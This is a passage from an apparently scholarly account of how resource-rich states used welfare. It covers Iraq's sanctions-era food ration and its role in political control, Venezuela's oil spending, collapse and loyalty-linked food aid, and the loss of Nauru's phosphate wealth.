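Iraqis depended heavily on the ration even when it was smallest. The UN's food agency, FAO, concluded that rationing prevented famine but that malnutrition rose as the ration shrank. The breakdown of the system in early 1991 supports this view. Bombing and fighting during the war and the uprisings stopped deliveries in many areas, and Drèze and Gazdar think famine conditions prevailed. Most of the families they interviewed had skipped meals, and some had eaten wild plants.

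### Who received the ration

Drèze and Gazdar found no household without a ration card in government territory, despite suspicions outside Iraq that Saddam was feeding his army and starving his opponents. They also found nobody who knew of such a household. They travelled the country without restriction in August and September 1991 with an interpreter they had chosen, and deliberately visited remote villages, ethnic minorities and areas hostile to the government.

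Of the 41 households asked how much flour they received, 36 reported exactly the official 8 kg per person, four slightly less and one slightly more. Only one household in the wider survey reported missing a month's food at any time other than the war and the uprisings. Agents overcharged a little, with the average customer paying 0.141 dinars for a kilo of flour instead of 0.115.

The survey covered only 58 households, which the researchers chose by knocking on the nearest door, so it could easily have missed a small excluded group, though it is unlikely to have missed a whole region or sect being excluded. Fear might have kept people from complaining, but one man who praised the ration cursed Saddam just as eloquently.

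Some people got more than others. Soldiers ate army food while their families went on collecting rations in their names. The historian Joseph Sassoon, whose work on the party archives Blaydes cites, found that party members, senior officers and civil servants often received a larger allocation. These advantages went to people who served the government rather than to any one religious group.

Equal rations also did not make children equally healthy. In 1996, 34% of children in the mainly Shia province of Basra were underweight, compared with 15% in Salah al-Din, Saddam's home province. Food was only part of the reason. After the 1991 war only a quarter of Basra's sewage pumping stations worked, and children with diarrhoea lose weight even if they have enough to eat. By 2003 the rates were much closer, at 15.6% in Basra and 13.1% in Salah al-Din.

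### What a ration card told the state

To get a ration card, a family had to show identity papers, a card containing security information, and proof of address endorsed by the neighbourhood headman. Families had to register again whenever they moved. Herald-Standard's *Iraq's ration system will be tested in war* quotes a foreign observer, de Rooy, who called the ration "a system of control" because of these requirements. Every card carried a quotation from Saddam about the ration's importance to the country's stability.

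The headman worked with local party officials who already knew a good deal about each family. According to Walter's *Contested City*, the party divided Baghdad into more than 400 neighbourhoods, some only a few blocks across, with a party cell in each. Local officials watched residents, handed out resources and advised on requests for help. A family hiding a son who had deserted from the army therefore had to keep dealing with officials who were looking for him.

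The government withheld rations from deserters, state employees who failed to turn up for work, and members of opposition groups. From 1994 to 1996 it also punished their families. Blaydes describes a recorded conversation in September 1994 in which senior officials discussed how they expected relatives to police one another, since a man might not desert if his family would go hungry as a result.

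At 1991 prices, the clerk's family described above had 448 dinars a month, counting wages and the value of its ration. Losing one adult's ration would have cost the family about 34 dinars, or 8% of the total. Under the family penalty, it would have lost its whole ration, worth 208 dinars, or 46% of the total.

The government eventually dropped the family penalty because it was alienating people who otherwise supported the government. Officials also worried that unfair distribution could lead to food riots. Even Saddam was limited in how far he could use hunger as a threat, although individuals could still lose their rations. The officials believed the threat reduced desertion, but their belief is weak evidence that it did. The government was also cutting off some deserters' ears, so the effect of withholding food is hard to isolate.

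These denials are compatible with what Drèze and Gazdar found. The family penalty began three years after their survey, and deserters in hiding were unlikely to talk to surveyors. Because nearly everyone else received food, losing it was a serious punishment. Iraqis did not have to join the party to receive the ration. Only 16.5% of the population were members by 2002, according to the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein's Ba'th Party*, a summary of a talk by Sassoon. Members could earn more, since party awards helped determine who got jobs, bonuses and pensions. The basic ration was a reward for staying out of trouble, whereas Venezuela's government later tied food boxes more closely to political support.

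Iraqis had some redress against a grocer who cheated them but very little against the state. They could petition the party, and Walter finds that many petitioners got what they asked for. But they had to beg for kindness, and the officials who decided their requests also reported on their loyalty.

### The Kurdish north

Saddam's government lost control of much of the Kurdish north after the uprisings of 1991 and could no longer run the ration there. UN agencies distributed food instead, often with relief organisations linked to Kurdish fighters. Under oil-for-food, Baghdad delivered food to the region and the UN handed it out.

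Under this arrangement, Baghdad supplied the food but did not manage the ration list, so it could not punish Kurdish deserters by striking them off. According to the Herald-Standard, Baghdad still gained some prestige because Kurds knew it was the source of the food.

Children in the north also seem to have eaten better. In Sulaymaniyya, a Kurdish province outside Saddam's control, the share of underweight children fell from 18.4% in 1996 to 7.2% in 2003. Blaydes notes that people widely believed the Kurdish authorities were more capable and less corrupt than the Ba'th Party. But the share fell further in Baghdad, where the party was strongest, from 28% to 7.9%. The north also has Iraq's best rain-fed farmland, so its lower malnutrition cannot all be due to who distributed the food.

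The Kurds escaped Saddam's conditions but depended on outside aid. In 1991 Drèze and Gazdar noted that the UN agencies might leave at the end of the year, and urged close attention to finding a more lasting system.

### Why a ruler with little money fed almost everyone

Sanctions left Saddam's government with about $800 million a year from smuggled oil, plus some hidden assets and gold. The smuggling income was roughly $40 a year for each of about 20 million Iraqis. Before oil-for-food, Iraq imported about $20 worth of goods per person a year. If the government had paid for all of these imports and used them all for the ration, they would have taken about half its smuggling income.

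In the earlier payoff example, a poor and threatened ruler does better to keep all his revenue than to spend half of it on welfare. Spending half would leave him better off only if it more than doubled his chance of survival. Most kinds of welfare would not do that, but food in a hungry country might. Suppose Saddam had a 0.8 chance of survival with the ration and a 0.3 chance without it. His expected revenue would then be 0.8 × $400 million = $320 million if he shared and 0.3 × $800 million = $240 million if he kept everything.

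The second probability could easily have been that low. Food prices rose 15- to 20-fold in the first year of sanctions while wages hardly moved, so ending the ration would have left most families, including those of ordinary soldiers, unable to eat. Drèze and Gazdar predicted in 1991 that the government would not dare to withdraw the ration unless it ran out of resources. Officials seem to have understood the risk, since party security reports contain complaints that rations were too small and, in 1993, an observation that larger rations had greatly improved public attitudes.

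The ration's true cost was also less than half of the smuggling income, because the government had stockpiled food before the crisis and could buy Iraqi grain with money it printed. It already had a ministry that imported food and decades of experience in selling it cheaply. Part of the explanation is therefore that Iraq had a capable welfare state when sanctions began.

Meanwhile Saddam saved money on more expensive benefits. Inflation reduced the average civil servant's salary to $2 or $3 a month between 1993 and 1999, but elite army units received their pay in US dollars, which Iraqi inflation did not erode. As in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the people who could most easily remove the ruler received private rewards, while the public received a cheap good that kept it from becoming desperate.

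The public threatened Saddam's rule in 1991, when rebels took much of southern Iraq. The government resumed rations there soon after crushing the uprisings. The ration began before the uprisings, so they can help explain why Saddam kept it, but not why he introduced it.

Saddam Hussein's generosity also had limits. He provided enough food to prevent famine, but for about five years he refused oil-for-food, the UN-supervised oil sales that would have let Iraqis eat better.

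### How sanctions increased dependence

In 1991 the ration made up 46% of the combined value of wages and rations for a clerk's family. By 1996, according to Gazdar, it made up about three-quarters of the purchasing power of an office worker's family. The ration had shrunk, but wages had lost value much faster.

Oil-for-food improved Iraqis' diets but did not make them more independent. Imports rose from about $20 to $130 per person a year, but the government could not spend the oil money on salaries for doctors or teachers. Gazdar compares the result to an efficient refugee camp. The programme also gave Saddam control of more goods, and he spent some of the import profits on gifts to loyal supporters.

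The sanctions probably made a revolt harder, even if they were meant to provoke one. In 1994 an Iraqi intellectual, quoted by Blaydes, described "a people whose energy is drained simply looking for the next meal". A family that received most of its living from the state also had more to lose by opposing it.

But dependence on the ration did not make everyone loyal. Blaydes finds that coup attempts became more frequent in the hardest years, many of them by officers with ties to Anbar, a mainly Sunni province that had once benefited from the government. As money ran short, Saddam concentrated jobs and privileges on people from around his home town of Tikrit. The ration did little to compensate officers who had lost their careers, and they had weapons and comrades that ordinary families lacked.

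### The dispute over child deaths

Later surveys contradict the large 1999 survey that was the main evidence for the claim that sanctions killed half a million Iraqi children. Many accounts from the 1990s make this claim, which would mean that the ration failed badly.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, carried out the 1999 survey with Saddam's government in the centre and south of Iraq. Interviewers visited 24,000 households and asked women about every child they had borne. According to MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999), deaths before the age of five apparently rose from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 130.6 in 1994–99. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

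The survey used a standard questionnaire and a large sample, and an independent panel found no problems with it. But the government, which wanted the world to blame sanctions for children's deaths, supplied the interviewers in the areas it controlled.

After the American-led invasion of 2003, interviewers asked women throughout Iraq about their children in three more surveys, which covered 21,000 households in 2004, 18,000 in 2006 and 36,000 in 2011. All three put child mortality in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000 and showed only a slight rise when sanctions began. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 figures to get sanctions lifted.

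Women may leave out deaths that happened long ago, which would make the later estimates too low. The 2004 survey's organisers suspected this and sent interviewers back to every household, but the death rate was still far below UNICEF's. Three surveys under new governments are also unlikely to have missed two-thirds of the deaths in the same way.

It is less certain who altered the figures and how. Dyson and Cetorelli infer the manipulation from the pattern of results and do not know whether it happened during the interviews or during data entry. A smaller survey in Baghdad in 1995, which led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths, had similar problems. When researchers returned to the mothers with foreign supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths the survey had recorded.

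The false figures were also useful to Saddam's enemies. In 2010 Tony Blair, British prime minister during the invasion, told an official inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per 1,000 and credited Saddam's removal. If the later surveys are right, most of that fall did not happen.

The correction makes the ration look more successful. Gazdar's 2002 article relied on the 1999 survey when it described mass deaths despite a working food system. Dyson and Cetorelli think the ration probably helped to keep mortality down. But nearly a fifth of children in Sulaymaniyya were still underweight in 1996, and Saddam's officials could not have manipulated the measurements there. Iraq's child mortality rate also stopped falling much while rates in neighbouring countries fell, and by 2010–15 it was about twice as high as theirs.

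### The ration without Saddam

The Seattle Times' *Food for thought* (2003) described a woman collecting her family's ration shortly before the invasion. She usually paid 60 cents for 180 pounds of food and 16 bars of soap. The war interrupted deliveries, but they resumed nationwide in June 2003 under the American-led occupation (Lawrence Journal-World, *Rations delivery resumes in Iraq*). About 45,000 agents collected supplies from warehouses under American guard.

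By that December, the occupation authority was considering major changes to the ration but had not published a plan, according to MERIP's *Iraqi Food Security in Hands of Occupying Powers* (2003). American officials favoured replacing food with cash. The ration was still in place when they handed power to an Iraqi government in June 2004.

Around 2008, al-Fadhily and Jamail reported that the government had cut the ration from ten items to five and that corruption and poor management were lowering the quality of what remained. Poor Iraqis still relied heavily on the ration. *Estimating the Welfare Costs of Reforming the Iraq Public Distribution System* (2017) finds that in 2012 it supplied 70% of the calories of the poorest 40% of the population and was worth up to 30% of income for the poorest tenth.

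In November 2012 the cabinet voted to replace the ration with 15,000 dinars (about $13) a month for each person. Clerics and politicians objected, and many people feared that traders would raise food prices as soon as the cash arrived. Iraqis also had reason to distrust cash, since inflation had destroyed the value of their wages in the 1990s. Within days the cabinet backed down and promised people a choice between cash and food.

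The World Bank estimated that reforming the ration could reduce the welfare of the poorest fifth of city households by up to 60%, compared with a fifth to a third for richer ones.

The ration still covered around 95% of Iraqis, according to a UN World Food Programme (WFP) assessment based on 2024 data. It has outlasted the sanctions and the ruler who introduced it, but WFP notes that the government's ability to shield people from high food prices depends heavily on oil revenue. Iraq normally ships most of its oil from Basra through the Strait of Hormuz, so the 2026 war put the ration's funding at risk just as regional food prices were rising.

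## Venezuela: boom spending, collapse and aid tied to loyalty

Unlike Iraqis, who could not vote Saddam Hussein out, Venezuelans had elected their presidents since 1958, and during the oil boom of the 2000s they repeatedly chose a government that spent heavily on the poor. Their welfare still began to collapse before the United States imposed broad economic sanctions. The government then used food and cash to hold on to power after most voters had turned against it.

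### The missions

Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, after two decades of economic decline. His best-known social programmes, the missions, began in 2003, when his opponents were collecting signatures for a vote to remove him. Chávez later said he started them after polls showed he would lose that vote. As in Oman, the government spent oil money on the public when its leader risked losing power, but in Venezuela the threat came from a vote.

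One mission put Cuban doctors in poor neighbourhoods, and in return Venezuela sold oil to Cuba on easy terms. Others taught adults to read, helped them finish school or sold cheap food through state shops called Mercal. Central government social spending rose from 8.2% of economic output in 1998 to 13.6% in 2006, and the state oil company, PDVSA, spent another 7.3% directly that year.

By official figures, the share of households in poverty fell from about 55% in 2003 to 21% in 2012. Starting from 2003 overstates the improvement, because a national strike had just badly damaged the economy. In 1998 the figure was about 44%. The boom also created jobs and raised wages, so the missions account for only part of the decline. The government said its literacy mission had taught 1.5 million people to read, but household surveys still found more than a million illiterate adults at the end of 2005,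 hardly fewer than before.

Venezuela also earned much less from oil per person than the small Gulf states. Its oil exports in 2012 were worth about $94 billion, or $3,200 per resident before costs. That is roughly a tenth of Kuwait's recent oil income per citizen.

### Why so little was left

Most of PDVSA's managers and many of its workers joined the strike of December 2002, which aimed to force Chávez out. For two months they nearly cut off the government's income, which no other group of workers could have done. When the strike failed, the government fired about 18,000 of them, roughly two-fifths of the company's staff.

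After that, Chávez controlled PDVSA's money. The company paid for missions itself and, from 2005, transferred billions of dollars to a development fund that he could spend outside the ordinary budget. PDVSA had lost many of its experienced engineers and invested too little in its wells. By outside estimates, output fell from 2.9 million barrels a day in 2001 to 2.4 million in 2012, although the company's workforce had more than doubled.

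Venezuela had a fund for saving oil income, which held about $7 billion in 2001. The government emptied it and borrowed as well. By 2012 the state and PDVSA owed foreigners more than $100 billion, including loans from China that they had to repay in oil. Chávez ran for re-election that year, and the government's deficit reached about 15% of economic output even though oil sold for over $100 a barrel.

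Price controls did further damage. From 2003 the government fixed the prices of basic foods, often below what they cost to produce, so farmers and factories produced less and the country imported more. It also sold dollars to approved importers at a fixed rate. By early 2014 a dollar cost about ten times as much on the black market. An importer could buy $1 million at the official rate, bring in $500,000 worth of goods and sell the other $500,000 on the black market for about five times what the whole million had cost.

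### The collapse

Chávez died in March 2013, and his vice-president, Nicolás Maduro, narrowly won the election to succeed him. When oil prices fell the following year, Maduro's government cut imports so it could keep paying foreign bondholders. By 2016 imports were about three-quarters lower than in 2012. Shops ran out of food and hospitals out of medicine. The government printed money to cover its deficit, and inflation reached 130,000% in 2018. The economy shrank by roughly three-quarters between 2013 and 2020.

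The best record of what happened to households is a survey by the Andrés Bello Catholic University (UCAB) in Caracas, which started it because official statistics had become scarce. UCAB's *Encuesta Nacional sobre Condiciones de Vida 2025* (2026) reports the share of households whose income was too low to cover basic needs (poverty) or even food (extreme poverty).

| Year | Poverty | Extreme poverty |
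|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 48.4% | 23.6% |
| 2016 | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| 2017 | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| 2018 | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| 2019–20 | 92.9% | 62.7% |
| 2025 | 68.5% | 31.7% |

The university measures poverty differently from the government, so these figures do not continue the official series. In its 2017 survey, nearly two-thirds of people reported losing weight over the year, an average of 11 kilograms. People's memories of their weight are unreliable, but health ministry records also showed a crisis, with infant deaths up 30% and maternal deaths up 66% in 2016. Maduro dismissed the health minister days after the figures appeared.

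Almost eight million Venezuelans have left the country. UCAB estimates the 2025 population at 28.5 million. The UN had forecast in 2015 that it would exceed 34 million by then. Emigration accounts for most of the gap, and more deaths and fewer births account for the rest.

Services have not recovered as incomes have. The share of households losing electricity for several hours every day rose from 21% in 2014 to 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds in education fell from 47% to 22%.

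### Oil price, policy or sanctions?

American sanctions on Venezuela mostly targeted individual officials until August 2017, when the United States banned new American lending to the government and PDVSA. In January 2019 the United States also blocked most oil trade with the company. Venezuela's government has repeatedly blamed sanctions for its difficulties (Curaçao Chronicle, *Delcy Rodríguez Condemns Political Pressure Through Food*).

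The table multiplies the average price of Venezuelan oil by outside estimates of output. The figures are approximate, and the last column overstates export income because it includes oil used at home.

| Year | Price per barrel | Barrels a day | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $103 | 2.4 million | $90 billion |
| 2016 | $35 | 2.15 million | $27 billion |
| 2018 | $61 | 1.35 million | $30 billion |
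| 2020 | $28 | 0.5 million | $5 billion |

Between 2012 and 2016 the yearly value of Venezuela's oil fell by $63 billion, almost entirely because the price dropped. Every oil exporter faced the lower price, but few suffered a similar crisis. Venezuela had no savings, large debts and an economy that could not replace the imports it lost. Poverty had reached 81.6% before the American lending ban, so sanctions cannot have started the crisis.

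Saving more would have delayed the crisis. Venezuela exported about $850 billion of oil between 1999 and 2014. Saving a tenth of that would have replaced the $63 billion a year for about 16 months. Saving a fifth would have covered almost three years, long enough to get through the worst of the price slump. No plausible fund could have made up for the loss of output that followed.

The argument about sanctions mostly concerns 2017 and 2018, when the oil price recovered but Venezuela's output fell by more than a third. The economist Francisco Rodríguez points out that Venezuelan and Colombian oil output declined in similar ways until August 2017, after which Colombia's stabilised and Venezuela's fell much faster. Without access to credit, PDVSA struggled to refinance its debts or pay the contractors who kept its wells working. Rodríguez attributes about half of the economy's contraction between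 2012 and 2020 to sanctions and other measures in the political conflict.

Critics such as Ricardo Hausmann, a former Venezuelan planning minister, think Colombia is a poor comparison because PDVSA was already failing. In November 2017, Maduro put a general with no oil experience in charge of the company while prosecutors were arresting dozens of its managers. The state also began to default on its bonds that month. These events came so soon after the lending ban that their effects cannot be separated from the ban's in annual figures.

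The case against the 2019 sanctions is stronger. Output fell from about 1.1 million barrels a day that January to less than 0.4 million in mid-2020. Nationwide power cuts and the pandemic contributed, but PDVSA had also lost its largest cash customer, and American threats frightened off other buyers.

Estimates of the harm to people are much weaker. Mark Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs linked more than 40,000 deaths in 2017 and 2018 to sanctions, based on a 31% rise in mortality. They did not estimate how many people would have died without sanctions, although hospitals were already short of medicine. The poverty rate is also a poor guide because it was already close to 90% and had little room to rise, but extreme poverty rose by 14 percentage points between the 2017 and 2018 surveys.

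UCAB credits the partial recovery since 2021 to the government's gradual removal of economic controls, which reduced inflation and let incomes grow. Most American sanctions were still in force during this recovery, although the United States let Chevron export Venezuelan oil again from late 2022. The evidence therefore suggests that the oil price and the government's policies caused the collapse, and that sanctions made it deeper and longer.

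### Why voting did not protect people

Even while elections still decided who governed, voters did not restrain the overspending. In 2012 they re-elected Chávez by 11 points. They could see a new clinic or apartment block, but much of the money went through funds that disclosed little about their spending, and the debts would not come due until later. An elected leader facing a close contest may have even more reason than a monarch to spend oil income at once.

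Voters turned against the government once the shops were empty. The opposition won 56% of the vote and about two-thirds of the seats in the December 2015 assembly election, according to ZNetwork's *Venezuela after Chavez*. But the outgoing assembly had just filled the Supreme Court with government allies, and the court struck down almost every law the new assembly passed. In 2016 the authorities halted a petition for a recall vote on Maduro. In 2017 a rival assembly made up of his supporters took over lawmaking.

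Venezuela is a difficult case for Wiens's argument that citizens with strong institutions can use them to control the rents. Venezuelans had an elected assembly and a constitutional right to recall their president. But the president already controlled the oil company and the courts, so the new assembly could not cut off his money or enforce its decisions.

Emigration further reduced voters' power over the government. Millions of the people most dissatisfied with it had left, and only about 69,000 Venezuelans abroad could vote in the 2024 presidential election.

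### The list of people who signed

The government began punishing political opponents long before money ran short. Between November 2002 and December 2003, more than 4.7 million people signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on Chávez's rule. A pro-government legislator published their names online. Chávez warned on television that anyone who signed would have their name "registered for history". He won the recall vote in August 2004 with 59%.

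Officials then received a computer program called Maisanta, which listed all 12.4 million registered voters. For each identity card number entered, the program showed whether the holder had signed the third petition and whether they took part in several of the social programmes.

*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) found that earnings fell by 5% and employment by 1.3 percentage points among the signers, whom the government could identify as opponents. An earlier version (2009) puts the fall in employment at 1.5 points and explains the method.

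"The Price of Political Opposition" matched the petitions to a national household survey by neighbourhood, sex and date of birth, and compared signers with non-signers among about 146,000 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. Before 2002, signers earned about 10% more than non-signers. The gaps in pay and employment stayed roughly constant until 2004, then shifted against signers in 2005, just after the Maisanta database spread through the public sector.

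The best evidence that the list caused the losses comes from comparing signers of different petitions. Maisanta showed who had signed the third petition, but not who had signed the first two. Signers of the third lost about 9% of their earnings, while people who had signed only the first or second had no measurable loss. A bad year for educated workers or certain industries should have hurt both groups. Hsieh and colleagues also found no similar drop among non-signers in the occupations and industries where signers were common.

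Signers' employment in state jobs fell by about a tenth as they moved into informal work with lower pay and less security. Some probably lost much more than the average. If one signer in ten lost half their income and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would still be 5%.

The survey did not reliably follow the same people, so the results describe groups, not individual careers. They cover jobs and pay but not access to the missions. Still, this is unusually good evidence that a government with plenty of oil money made loyalty a condition of employment. Oil prices in 2005 and 2006 were the highest in two decades, so the government did not need to save on salaries.

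### Food boxes and the Fatherland Card

In 2016 Maduro's government created local committees to deliver boxes of subsidised flour, rice, oil and other staples. Venezuelans call both the committees and the boxes CLAP, from the committees' Spanish initials. Activists from the ruling party ran many of the committees. *Delcy pidió en Roma lo que el chavismo negó con los CLAP* (Prado, 2026) quotes Aristóbulo Istúriz, then vice-president, describing them as political cadres.

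In 2017 the government introduced the Fatherland Card, an identity card with a code that officials can scan. People need it to receive the boxes, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). The card is linked to an online platform that distributes aid and asks users about their finances, shopping and relationships. The platform's website is registered to the ruling party rather than a government agency. The card's records also include party membership and benefits received, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018), an opposition-leaning summary of a Reuters investigation.

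Caracas Chronicles' *In the Carnet de la Patria we trust* (2017) describes a queue for the new card, where staff asked applicants which party they supported. One woman had come because a friend had heard a rumour that people without a card would soon lose their food. She knew an opposition supporter who had already registered just in case.

Surveys do not suggest that the government fed only its supporters. UCAB found that 81.7% of households received CLAP boxes in 2025, including 63% of non-poor households. But deliveries were irregular, and only a third of recipients, or about 27% of all households, got a box at least monthly. *Derecho a la alimentación* (2026), by the Venezuelan rights group Provea, cites another survey in which only 39.5% of households had access to the boxes in 2025, down from 54.5% in 2024. The two surveys probably counted occasional deliveries differently.

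*The Maduro Diet*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that CLAP boxes were the main source of food for 83% of pro-Maduro voters but only 14% of independents. It also found that 73% of pro-Maduro voters could eat three meals a day, compared with 54% of independents. Favouritism could explain why Maduro's supporters ate better, or people who happened to receive more food may have supported him out of gratitude. If poor people were more likely to support him, that could explain why his supporters relied more on the boxes, but not why they ate better.

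Broad coverage can be a means of control, as it was with Iraq's ration. The number of food boxes may have varied with the danger to the government. It was 11 million in February 2019, just after the opposition leader Juan Guaidó claimed the presidency with American support, and 2.5 million in November. These figures come from a Venezuelan group cited in *Social Control*, published by the US military's magazine Diálogo Américas. Oil sanctions were also leaving less money to import food later that year, so the decline alone does not prove a political motive.

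The government also replaced wages with bonuses that it could change at will. Provea puts the minimum wage at $1.10 a month in 2025. UCAB found that 77% of households had received at least one bonus in the past year, but that extremely poor households received about half as much money as those that were not poor. This was because bonuses had become a substitute for state employees' pay. Like the Saudi payments of 2026, they favoured these workers over people in need.

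### Pressure at elections

On election days the ruling party set up "red points", stalls near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned. According to the OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region*, Maduro announced in April 2018 that he intended to reward people who registered at these stalls after voting in the May presidential election. Some cardholders then received text messages thanking them for their support. Prado cites the nutritionist Susana Raffalli, who recalls that the people planning food deliveries called the residents on their maps "electors" and that coverage changed around elections.

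Scanning the card recorded that someone had come to vote, but not whom they voted for. The OAS collected many testimonies that officials used the card to check how people voted, but this testimony is better evidence that voters feared being checked than that officials could see their choices. Fear of losing food could still bring reluctant supporters to the polls and discourage others from joining a boycott.

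Food aid did not win Maduro the 2024 presidential election, and his government relied on force to stay in power. UCAB found that 88.9% of households received CLAP boxes that year. Yet the opposition collected tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, and its candidate had about two-thirds of the vote on them. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, and security forces arrested some 2,000 people after the protests that followed.

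### Who controls the oil money in 2026

American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Most of the old ruling elite stayed in power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry*. The United States took control of oil exports, and Venezuela's government agreed to submit monthly budget requests to the US State Department to receive its share of the revenue.

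Buyers of Venezuelan oil pay into an account that the US Treasury manages. The account was first held in Qatar and later at Citibank in New York, according to Democracy Now!'s *El Gobierno de EE.UU. recibió más de 12.000 millones de dólares* (2026). In November the accounting firm KPMG reported that sales had brought in $12.26 billion by the end of September and almost 99% had gone back to Venezuela (Naharnet's *US returns over $12 bn in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (2026)). Total sales came to about $430 per Venezuelan for nine months.

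The audit improves on the secrecy that the Council on Foreign Relations criticised in June and on Maduro's practice, but it does not name the 20 companies that bought the oil and gold. Most of the money went to people and businesses in Venezuela that bought dollars through commercial banks, while about $133 million paid directly for the government's supplies and services. Tracing dollars to a bank's customers does not show how much reached people who depended on food aid.

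American control may last well beyond the current sales. Mishra (2026), in *US secures access for majority control of 65bbbl of Venezuelan oil*, reports an agreement giving the US government majority control over about 65 billion barrels of reserves.

*Fin del CLAP dejó a jefes de calle sin el chantaje* (El Carabobeño, 2026) reports that the food boxes had largely disappeared by June 2026, though no decree had ended them. That month, *Plan alimentario beneficia a más de 4 millones de familias en 2026* (CiudadCCS, 2026) reported the official claim that the government's food plan was serving more than four million families.

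In October Rodríguez told a UN food forum in Rome that food should never be a tool of political pressure. Less than two weeks later she ordered an increase in CLAP coverage to four million families, according to La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez activa plan "Venezuela Alimenta" para alcanzar el hambre cero* (2026). She presented this as an expansion, but four million is only about half the 7.6 million households that UCAB counted in 2025. She also ordered an increase in school meals, from 2.5 million to four million children a day.

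By then the monthly minimum wage was worth only cents, and the government was topping it up with bonuses of about $240. Workers have a much weaker legal claim to the bonuses than to the wage. The American officials who approve the release of the oil money do not answer to Venezuelan voters.

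## Nauru: when the resource and the savings run out

Venezuela's income collapsed while most of its oil was still in the ground. Nauru (now officially Naoero), a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, exported nearly all of its easily mined phosphate, which is used to make fertiliser. It then lost most of the savings meant to replace that income.

### Who received the phosphate income

German administrators paid Nauru's landowners for the phosphate under their land but put most of the income into a fund for running the island, as Hughes explains in *From Riches to Rags* (2004). Australian forces took the island in 1914, and a company run for the British, Australian and New Zealand governments later sold the phosphate to those countries' farmers below the world price, so the farmers received most of the rent. Nauruans negotiated the world price in 1963 and won independence in 1968. Viviani's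 *Nauru* (1970) treats control of the phosphate as an even more important goal than independence.

The new government bought the mining rights for 21 million Australian dollars. Landowners kept receiving royalties, and the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust invested money for the public and the landowners. Nauruans paid no income tax until 2014. They had free schooling and health care, including treatment in Australia, and many had government jobs. Workers from Kiribati, Tuvalu and China did most of the mining.

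### How rich were Nauruans?

Hughes puts Nauru's economic output per head at $50,000 in 1975, second only to Saudi Arabia's, and many later accounts repeat this. Her export table does not support the figure. Nauru exported 1.53 million tonnes of phosphate that year at about US$68 a tonne, for a total of US$104 million. That is US$15,000 for each of its roughly 7,000 residents, before mining costs. At 2000 prices, those exports were worth A$45,000 per resident, so Hughes's figure is probably in Australian dollars at later prices. The ranking is also doubtful, because Kuwait was richer per head than Saudi Arabia in 1975.

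Nauruans were still very rich. Even after subtracting 30% for mining costs, as Hughes does, phosphate earned more per resident than US GDP per head. But 1975 was an exceptional year. In 1976 the price and the tonnage each fell by about half, so the value of exports fell by three-quarters.

The table averages Hughes's figures by decade, in 2000 prices and before mining costs. It assumes 7,000 residents in the 1970s, 8,000 in the 1980s and 10,000 in the 1990s.

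| Decade | Tonnes a year | Yearly value | Yearly value per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1.7 million | A$162 million | A$23,000 |
| 1980s | 1.5 million | A$119 million | A$15,000 |
| 1990s | 0.6 million | A$38 million | A$4,000 |

The trust was worth A$1.3 billion in 1990 (Howes and Surandiran 2021, *Nauru*), or about A$200,000 for each of some 6,500 citizens. That would have given them a comfortable income if the government had left the capital alone.

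### How the savings disappeared

Nauru's troubles seem to have come more from falling phosphate output than from falling prices. SPREP, a Pacific environmental organisation, dates them to a fall in the world price around 1988, but Hughes's figures show the price rising from $36 to $42.50 a tonne between 1988 and 1991, while exports fell from 1.5 million tonnes to 0.5 million. The government did not cut spending to match. According to SPREP, it drew on the trust and on its savings at the Bank of Nauru.

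Many of the investments were already doing badly. Nauru had bought property in Australia, the United States, the Philippines and around the Pacific. Hughes writes that sellers in Melbourne charged Nauru grossly inflated prices and that local estate agents knew this but did not warn it. She also cites an estimate that the national airline lost A$40 million to A$80 million a year. Even the lower figure is more than the value of an average year's phosphate exports in the 1990s. At that rate, the airline lost about as much in a month as the $3 million Nauru put into a failed London musical, which is popularly blamed for the country's financial troubles.

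Nauru also put $60 million into dubious bank instruments through an Australian law firm. According to the firm's history, published by Allens, a partner in its London office helped with a first major transaction for the trust in December 1991. Hughes writes that a partner later disappeared with $6 million and that Nauru recovered only some of its money.

By the 1990s the government was mortgaging its investments to keep spending at the level of the boom years. This hid the loss for a while, because Nauru still owned the buildings. But it owed interest on the loans, and the lender could seize the buildings if Nauru missed a payment. By 2004 the trust was worth A$0.3 billion. Hughes valued the country's communal assets, net of debt, at no more than A$30 million, which was less than A$3,000 per resident.

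The government tried to raise money by using its powers as a state. It registered more than 450 shell banks and by 2003 had sold over 1,000 passports. At $1,500 each, 1,000 passports would have brought in only $1.5 million. In 2002 the US Treasury named Nauru a money-laundering concern and moved to bar American banks from dealing with Nauru's banks.

Hughes calculates that Nauru could have had more than A$8 billion if it had invested half of its export income since 1968 at 7% a year. She calls this return conservative, but her figures are in constant prices, so the return would have to be 7% after inflation. Her plan also leaves only a fifth of exports for all public and private consumption. Investing a quarter of exports at 4% after inflation would have been less demanding and still given Nauru about A$2.2 billion by 2001, or almost A$200,000 per resident.

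Hughes had a stake in this history because she helped negotiate the 1963 price and plan Nauru's early finances. But Howes and Surandiran also conclude that the government spent most of the boom income on consumption and high public wages, and that many of its investments were unsound.

### Unpaid wages and royalties

Public employees' wages first fell into arrears in the 1990s. In December 2003 the government could not pay its employees for Christmas until Australia sent $1.2 million. Nauru then failed to repay a loan from the American lender GE Capital, and receivers moved to recover about A$240 million, according to Time's *Can Nauru Stay Afloat?* (2004). The country lost its satellite link in March 2004 because it had not paid the subscription.

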